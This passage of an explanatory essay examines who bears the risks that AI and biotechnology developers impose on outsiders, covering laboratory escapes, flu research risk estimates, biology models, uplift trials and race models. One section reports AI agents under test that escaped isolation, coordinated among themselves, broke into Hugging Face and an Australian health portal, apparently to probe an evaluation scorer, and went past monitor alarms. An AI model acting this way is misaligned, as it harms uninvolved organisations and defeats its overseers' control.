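# Who is responsible for the risks that AI and biotechnology developers impose on other people

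## What does it mean for a developer's risk to fall on others?

Companies that build advanced AI and laboratories that study dangerous pathogens could badly harm people who have nothing to do with their work. The developers choose how much risk to take, but other people bear much of it. This problem is much older than either field, and societies manage it with tools such as liability, insurance, audits and licensing. People disagree about which of these tools suit AI and biotechnology, who should set the acceptable level of risk, and who should be held responsible for any harm.

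### A flu virus and a biology model

In 2011 two research groups, one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and one at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. People caught the wild virus from birds and hardly ever from each other. Of the 854 human cases recorded up to 2016, 52% were fatal, compared with roughly 2.5% in the 1918 pandemic.

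The researchers benefited by publishing two papers in leading journals. Their supporters hoped the public would benefit too, since health officials who knew which mutations to look for might spot a coming pandemic sooner. The researchers and their funders decided to do the work. An American advisory board made recommendations once the papers were on their way to print. It first advised leaving out key methods and sequences, and later approved revised versions. If the virus had escaped, or someone had used the papers to make it, the victims could have been almost anyone who can catch flu, and almost none of them had any say in the decision.

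In the more recent AI case, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons, but rates its biological and chemical capability as High, one step below the top of the company's own scale.

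OpenAI and its customers are the first to benefit from the Rosalind models, and patients may benefit later. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, and by OpenAI's own measurements the new version succeeds at 61.3% of a set of tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0%. OpenAI also decides who gets access. Each organisation has to show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use and proper control over its own staff's access. OpenAI trained the previous version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relied on vetting customers as the primary safeguard. According to *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, OpenAI's safety document for that version, the company's Safety Advisory Group approved this plan. If a customer, or someone who stole a customer's password, used the model to help make a pathogen, most of the people who fell ill would never have dealt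 with OpenAI.

OpenAI is not unusual here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and told prospective investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* relates. It could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. (To "gain" from such work need not mean to make a profit: Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Sales, market position and the value of the shares count too.)

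### Dual use, third parties, externalities and diffuse risk

The altered virus and the biology model are both *dual use*, meaning that they serve good purposes but could also cause serious harm. Nearly any knowledge can hurt somebody, so the term is limited to serious harm. In protein design, the good and bad uses can be closely related. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code, and that proteins based on those designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets in laboratory tests. A scientist might want such a protein to block a signal that helps cancer cells evade the immune system. But a 2025 letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, warned that people could misuse generative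 AI tools in biology to make viruses more virulent or to design toxins.

Researchers can also discover a harmful use without looking for it. Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus to sterilise mice, as a step towards controlling plagues of rabbits, and reported in 2001 that it killed the mice instead, including vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which does.

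A *third party* is someone harmed by an activity who neither carried it out nor had a contract with those who did. If a technician catches flu in the laboratory where she works and passes it to her neighbour, the neighbour is a third party but the technician is not. Similarly, if an AI model disrupts the network of a hospital that has no contract with the model's developer, the hospital is a third party. A drug company that licenses the same model is not, and can seek a remedy under its contract if the model ruins its data.

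An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), describes the harmful kind as "not internalized to any economic transaction". When a developer sells access to a model, the price reflects what the buyer will pay and what the seller has to spend. It reflects a stranger's chance of dying in an epidemic only if something, such as the threat of a lawsuit, makes the developer account for it. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) says that AI developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable systems, while third parties, who have no choice in the matter, bear most of the risk. He calls this the primary market failure in AI risk, though he asserts the split without measuring it. His description fits an engineered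 epidemic, which would mostly hurt people outside the transaction, better than it fits bad medical advice that a model gives its own user.

Much of this risk is also *diffuse*, meaning a small chance of harm to each of very many people. No one's share is large enough to justify hiring a lawyer or even writing to complain, while the developer's gain is concentrated and the developer has staff to defend it. A diffuse risk can still be severe. Road accidents kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, a few at a time, so insurers and courts have had plenty of practice dealing with them. An engineered pandemic could give each person an equally small yearly chance of dying, but the deaths would come all at once, and nobody would have had comparable practice.

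### Accident, misuse and unauthorised action

Harm can reach outsiders by accident, through misuse by someone else, or because an AI system acts outside its instructions. People often call all three "risk" without distinguishing them, but each raises a different question about responsibility.

In an accident, such as when a seal fails or a worker carries a virus home, nobody means any harm. The dispute is then about whether the laboratory took the precautions that a sensible laboratory takes. Another question is whether even a careful laboratory should pay, since it chose to keep the virus, a choice its neighbours didn't make.

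With misuse there is an obvious culprit, namely the person who uses the virus, the paper or the model to hurt people. What remains open is how much responsibility stays with whoever supplied the means. That depends on what the supplier could foresee and what it could have stopped. Developers can sometimes stop quite a lot. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A company that can detect such use will find it harder to argue, after a disaster, that misuse was out of its hands. (It might also, less happily, be tempted to look less closely.)

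Unauthorised action by an AI system is the newest of the three, and the hardest to fit into existing ideas of blame. Anthropic told investors in its filing that models could act against a user's original intent, for instance by gaining access to third parties' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It gave recent cybersecurity incidents as examples. There may be no human wrongdoer in such a case, because the user gave a harmless instruction, the firm that deployed the model connected it to the internet, and the developer trained it without wanting or expecting what it did. In biology, the danger still lies in the future. According to Homeland Security News Wire, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. The article says the danger comes from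 agents with broad research goals, outside tools and weak supervision.

OpenAI uses much the same division. Its safety document for the GPT-6.2 models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists "malicious misuse by human actors" separately from "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior". The distinction matters because a precaution against one risk may do little about another. Vetting customers keeps out strangers with bad intentions, but it does much less to guard against an approved scientist's mistakes. For those, OpenAI has a separate rule that qualified people must review the output before it informs an experiment. Vetting does even less to guard against a model that exceeds its instructions once an approved customer has set it running.

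The same harm can fit more than one category, and the category chosen may determine who pays for it. Suppose a company gives an AI agent far more access than the job needs, and the agent does damage with it. One lawyer could call this unauthorised action by the model and hold the developer responsible, while another could call it the company's accident.

### The parties and their tools

Nine parties recur in arguments about this kind of risk.

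| Party | Part in the activity | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the AI model | What the model can do, what it refuses, who gets access |
| Deployer | Puts the model to work in a product or an organisation | The tools and permissions the model has |
| User | Gives the model its task | The purpose, and the checks on the result |
| Laboratory | Handles pathogens and runs experiments | The choice of experiment, and containment |
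| Research funder | Pays for the experiments | Which projects go ahead, and on what terms |
| DNA supplier | Makes DNA to order | Which sequences and customers to accept |
| Insurer | Takes on part of a firm's losses for a premium | The price and conditions of cover |
| State | Makes and enforces the law | The rules, and much of the research money |
| Public | Bears much of the harm and shares in the benefits | Votes and, after an injury, lawsuits |

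One organisation can have several roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys its models. The British state is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up the search for medicines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Through the lab, the government would work with companies whose conduct it may later have to judge.

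Liability lets people who have been harmed seek compensation in court from those responsible. Insurance moves a loss from the firm to an insurer in return for a premium. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. Licensing requires an authority's permission to begin or continue an activity.

Licensing and audits work mainly before harm occurs. A licensing authority can stop a project, while an auditor can only report a problem for someone else to act on. Liability and insurance provide compensation afterwards, but they also affect conduct beforehand because firms anticipate the bill. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the prospect of adverse judgments or costly settlements can push AI companies towards safer practices. An insurer can also charge a careless firm more or refuse to cover it. Besides deterrence, insurance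 serves to narrow the gap between those who win and those who lose from a new technology, according to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI risks are so hard to price that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether, and that audits could supply the data insurers lack. It is doubtful that insurers could cover the largest losses at any price, as Anthropic told its own investors.

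### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans a project with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. An $80 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.05%.

The average, or expected, harm is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss:

- Without the precaution: 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion.
- With the precaution: 0.05% × $1 trillion = $500 million.

So the precaution is worth $500 million to the public and costs $80 million, a net gain to society of $420 million. But a developer who will never pay for the harm gains nothing from the precaution and loses $80 million by buying it. A developer who would pay until the money ran out is somewhere in between. The developer could skip the precaution without being malicious or wrong about the odds. Developers would not learn from experience to take it either, because out of a thousand such projects without the precaution,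 about 999 would end with no harm done. Spread across some eight billion people, the $500 million comes to about six cents each, so the risk looks small to each potential victim.

The example simplifies real decisions. Nobody can look up the 0.1% chance. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that its biology tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause harm. The $80 million cost can also be hard to estimate, because a precaution is often a delay and the cost is business that goes to a rival. Anthropic told investors that holding back a model for more testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Finally, the $500 million is an average, and people who dread a catastrophe more than the same loss in small pieces would pay more than that to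 halve the chance.

### Benefits reach outsiders too

Externalities can be benefits as well as harms. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra hopes that AI will speed up drug discovery and bring new cures for diseases like cancer and Alzheimer's. Most of the people such cures would save will never have bought anything from an AI company. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces wider access to its biology model for vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness. If that work succeeds, it will also protect people who have no dealings with OpenAI.

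An external risk alone therefore does not show that a project should stop. In the invented example, the project with its precaution costs society $580 million: $80 million for the precaution and $500 million in remaining expected harm. If its total benefits to everyone, after ordinary running costs, are $2 billion, stopping it would be a mistake. Running it without the precaution would also be a mistake, but a smaller one. Whether to run a project is a separate question from how carefully to run it.

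Adding everything up this way hides who benefits and who is harmed. The people who get the cure may not be the people who would have died in the outbreak, and a net gain does not compensate those who are harmed. The benefits are also less certain than they sound. The flu experiments could save lives only if someone turned the finding into a vaccine or a better warning system, governments paid for it and got it to people, and the next pandemic strain resembled the one from the laboratory, whereas an escaped virus could have killed people without any of these steps.

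The flu researchers might have learned some of what they wanted to know from a weakened virus, or from single proteins with no live virus present. Supporters of the experiments reply that only a complete, living virus can prove that the dangerous change is possible. They may be right, but then the extra danger has to be weighed against the value of that extra proof, not the value of flu research in general.

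## What harm has reached outsiders, and how much worse could it be?

Microbes that escaped from laboratories have killed people who never worked with them, and one escape or failed vaccine trial may have started a pandemic. AI's record is shorter and much milder. In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into the systems of companies and governments that had no part in the tests, but no account of these intrusions mentions a death or an injury. People can only estimate the likelihood of far worse harm from smaller pieces of evidence, and two such estimates for flu research differ by a factor of millions.

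### Escapes from laboratories

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over houses and workshops to the south. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that lay directly downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak was limited to those who had breathed in the spores.

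In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus. She died that September, the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother caught the disease from her but survived. Health officials vaccinated or quarantined hundreds of people to stop it from spreading further. The official inquiry suspected that the virus had travelled through an air duct, but experts still disagree about how it reached her.

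In 2004, a student caught SARS at a virology institute in Beijing. Her mother caught it from her and died, and nine people fell ill in total.

The escape that may have killed the most people is also the least certain. An H1N1 flu that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 was almost identical genetically to strains from around 1950. A flu virus that had spread among people for those 27 years would have picked up many mutations, so this one had presumably been kept in a freezer. It spread around the world, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to the earlier strains, and killed 700,000 people by a commonly quoted estimate. A laboratory accident could explain the outbreak, but the biosecurity researchers Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial gone wrong was more likely. No institution has accepted responsibility, and nobody has proved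 which one was responsible. Scientists and governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19, so it can't count as a documented escape.

No one has shown that any of these outbreaks came from a virus that scientists had deliberately made more transmissible. But the outbreaks do show that containment fails in practice, and that outsiders may not learn the cause for years. Escapes can also harm people without making them ill. The foot-and-mouth virus that escaped from the Pirbright site in England in 2007 hurt farmers by infecting their cattle. The list is probably incomplete, because it includes an escape only if somebody traced the illness back to a laboratory.

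### How many deaths should a flu laboratory expect?

The ferret experiments of 2011 raised the possibility of a virus as deadly as H5N1 that would spread like ordinary flu. They are the best-known example of *gain-of-function research of concern*, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argued that even a moderate programme of such work would pose substantial risks to human life. Later that year Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, published an estimate of the risk.

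They counted in laboratory-years, where one laboratory-year is one high-containment laboratory at work for one year.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches the virus, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that this infection spreads around the world | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Deaths in that pandemic | 2 million | 1.4 billion |

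The 0.2% comes from records of American laboratories that handled dangerous microbes, which showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years. The estimate for the second step comes from epidemic models. Its range is wide because an outbreak often dies out by chance while only a few people have the virus, and because quarantine may not catch it in time.

The number of deaths depends mostly on how lethal the virus is. The top figure is roughly the toll if a third of seven billion people catch it and 60% of those die, while the bottom one requires a fatality rate of about one in a thousand. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* puts the death rate among people who caught the wild virus in the early 2000s at more than 60%. But such rates cover only the cases that doctors recorded, so they probably overstate how lethal the virus is. A virus that has adapted to spread between people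 may also be milder.

If the chance of a pandemic is 0.1% per laboratory-year, the expected deaths are 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year, the range Lipsitch and Inglesby published. At 0.01%, both ends are ten times lower. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the same inputs would give an 18% chance of at least one infected worker and a 1% to 10% chance of a pandemic.

In a 2015 reply, Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch ferret experiments, calculated that work like his would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a yearly chance of about 3 in 100 billion. Even with the worst death toll in the table, that would mean about 0.04 expected deaths a year, compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure of 1.4 million.

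Almost all of this gap comes from the first two steps. Fouchier rejected the 0.2% because it is an average that includes other microbes and laboratories with fewer precautions than his. His staff used sealed equipment, wore protective clothing, were vaccinated against H5N1, and would have gone into isolation and taken antiviral drugs after an accident. He estimated how much each precaution cut the risk and multiplied the reductions together. He also doubted that a virus that spread between ferrets would necessarily spread between people.

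Multiplying the risk reductions from separate precautions works only if the precautions fail independently. Suppose that two barriers each fail one time in a hundred. Both fail together one time in ten thousand if the failures are unrelated, but much more often if the same mistake can defeat both. In 2014, for example, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. Such a mistake can weaken several precautions at once, because vaccines and isolation rules do less good when nobody knows which virus a sample contains.

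Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average. But his figure is a best case, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's is for a typical laboratory, which is more useful for deciding whether the field should expand. Neither side was neutral, since Fouchier was judging the danger of his own experiments and Lipsitch was campaigning to halt them. The US government hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to examine the risks. Its 2016 assessment mainly compared kinds of experiment with one another, because there was too little data on human error to estimate absolute probabilities.

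When estimates are this far apart, the decision to approve research depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors would treat creating potential pandemic viruses as unjustified unless an objective, quantitative analysis showed otherwise. A funder who started from the opposite presumption could approve the work on the same evidence.

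### AI agents in other people's systems

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, discovered an intruder in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company told users that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the AI agents responsible were its own. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards, and they had escaped the environment meant to isolate them.

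Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages when they should have had no contact with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Its investigation covered only part of the episode, mostly 7 to 13 July, and its staff relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous records, though they say these tools are often unreliable.

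According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account at a second company and an application run by a customer of a third. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the break-in to the police. It also advised its users to change their access keys. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

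Hugging Face has not published a figure for its losses. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. He wanted it for research on better defences, so the sum is a poor measure of the damage. He told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long lawsuit, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). A New York non-profit has sued OpenAI, saying it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

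OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board and saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July the company found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. It made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them.

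OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. It made the connection three days later. As a customer, OpenAI had a contract with Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. OpenAI also says that a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, it already ran such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests.

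OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The first happened in April, and two of the organisations had noticed nothing, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The evidence about Google is weaker. A Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions in passing that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, but it doesn't name them or describe any damage.

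In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, not to take a hacking test. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had blocked it from getting some information. It retrieved health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen any patient's records.

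Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It told the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

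Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The government still had to set up a taskforce, open a forensic investigation and plan to move the portal's data somewhere safer. It also had to ask why its own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

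Most victims in these cases needed the developer to tell them what had happened. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the Medicare breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard each developer looks, and a developer that never looks will appear to have had none. But a notification doesn't necessarily mean serious harm, and there is no public estimate of these organisations' total losses.

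### Can a chatbot help a beginner make a virus?

No public evidence shows that anyone has released a pathogen made with AI help. Researchers have instead tried to measure *uplift*, which is how much using AI increases a person's ability to do harm. Many earlier studies asked people to write plans or answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 beginners in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

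The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety filters. Both groups worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

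Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance. With only nine successes in total, the result is also statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and had sized the trial accordingly. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

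Some of the secondary results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group 68.8% managed to grow cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The team pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had fixed in advance.

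The AI models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and beginners could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. These weaknesses may not last, because newer models make different mistakes and people are getting better at using them. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

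Developers rate their own models. GPT-Rosalind-6 has a High rating for biological capability, which OpenAI's 2025 rules define as meaningful help that would enable a novice with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, Critical, covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people.

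A developer can rate a model High because it cannot rule out that the model gives novices this kind of help, without proof that it does. When OpenAI first treated GPT-5 as High, in August 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a comparable danger. Both models were available in the trial, GPT-5 only from the 28th day, and the people who used them did not complete the sequence significantly more often. The trial could easily have missed a real effect, so this result doesn't refute the ratings.

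### Why sceptics think catastrophic AI risk is unproven

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past frequencies to work from, and there is no well-tested theory of AI like the one used to make predictions about asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on the judgement of forecasters, who disagree enormously and have no record of being right about events of this kind. The flu dispute makes this objection harder to dismiss, because the two sides had decades of laboratory records and their estimates still differed by a factor of millions.

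A sceptic can also point out that the harm in 2026 was limited. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed it within days. According to Jacobs, some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment, and OpenAI's own account suggests that wider monitoring would have caught the problem in time. On this reading, the episode was a serious security failure with familiar remedies. Mass deaths would require several further steps that nobody has observed, such as agents continuing to operate despite determined efforts to stop them, or a beginner turning a model's advice into a virus that spreads.

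This argument works against anyone who claims to know that a catastrophe is coming, but it is a weaker reason to expect none. OpenAI has its own reasons for calling the July incident a "warning shot", but the incident did show that hundreds of agents can cooperate in an attack that no human ordered, which had previously been conjecture. A short record without disaster is also weak evidence about rare disasters. By the usual 95% standard, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from close to zero to 26%.

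## Why might developers accept more risk than the public would?

A developer can take more risk than the public would choose even if none of its staff are reckless. The company may not have to pay for harm to strangers. Its managers may fear that careful companies lose to careless ones, or may honestly misjudge a project that other groups have turned down. They may also know things about the danger that outsiders don't. These causes often occur together, but any one can be absent, and the actions of AI companies in 2026 fit some causes better than others.

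### Harm that the firm does not pay for

The hypothetical developer with no reason to buy an $80 million precaution is the simplest case. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied how the same gap affects how quickly a whole economy adopts a risky technology.

In the model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will have disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If a disaster does come, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology has become more powerful.

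A planner who cared about everyone would introduce the new technology first in the industries where it could do the least damage, and speed up as evidence of its safety accumulated. She would switch an industry to the technology once the extra output outweighed the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the industry gets stuck with the technology, and the size of the damage. A firm makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it would bear itself, so it switches earlier.

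Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and damage of one to five times an industry's output. Half of the industries that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. They assume that a firm counts only the square root of the damage, so it treats damage worth four times its output as if it were worth twice its output. With these numbers, their equations give full adoption after about 31 years if firms decide, compared with about 43 if the planner does.

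If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the planner takes longer still, almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong, while a short delay costs little compared with benefits that keep growing. (This holds only when the possible damage exceeds the benefit. When the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.)

Industries may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order, with dangerous uses coming early because they are profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A single tax on all users of the technology would slow adoption without correcting the order. A tax set separately for each industry, equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore, would correct both the pace and the order. Without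 such a tax, a regulator could keep the industries where the technology is most dangerous from using it until the risk looked low enough.

The problem disappears if firms pay for all the harm they cause. It can also reverse if firms don't keep the full value of what they produce, as the model assumes they do. A company whose discoveries mostly benefit patients and imitators has a reason to go too slowly, and real AI companies have reasons to go too fast as well as too slowly. The model also describes firms that use a technology, not the ones that invent it, and its 20% figure is double the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk. Its conclusion that firms move too fast is therefore more believable than the specific dates it gives.

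### Cutting corners to win a race

Companies might cut corners on safety even if a disaster would hurt them badly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen among teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

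In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its enmity toward rivals, falling from 1 at zero enmity to 0 at full enmity, when the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that trims its safety slightly is slightly more likely to win. Its AI also becomes slightly more dangerous, but this matters to the team only if it wins. With two teams it wins half the time, and with five only a fifth of the time, so in the larger race it has less reason to hold back. The two effects balance when

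safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies this and their other formulas to a race with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

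More knowledge adds danger because teams can see when cutting corners will help them win. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. At full enmity its safety equals its lead, so a team 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3, and one with a rival just behind it has to drop nearly all its precautions. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether the race is close, so cutting corners might add danger without helping it win.

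There are exceptions. If rivals are fairly friendly and capability has little effect on who wins, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability has a large effect on who wins, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team will rarely beat many others.

The pressure goes away when skill matters much more than cutting corners, and it eases when rivals trust each other, merge or make an agreement that holds. The model also assumes a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real companies release one AI system after another, and a company in third place can do harm too. It leaves out customers, who may prefer the safer product, in which case competition improves safety. Customers are less likely to prefer it when the danger is to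 somebody else. For instance, a DNA supplier that pays to screen its orders can lose business to cheaper rivals that don't.

In the model, knowing how capable the teams are is what causes trouble. The model also includes no regulator or other outsider who could use information about safety to make anyone behave better. It is therefore not a reason for AI companies to keep quiet about dangers.

### One optimist is enough

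Even if developers ignored money and rivals and cared only about the common good, too many harmful projects would still go ahead, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

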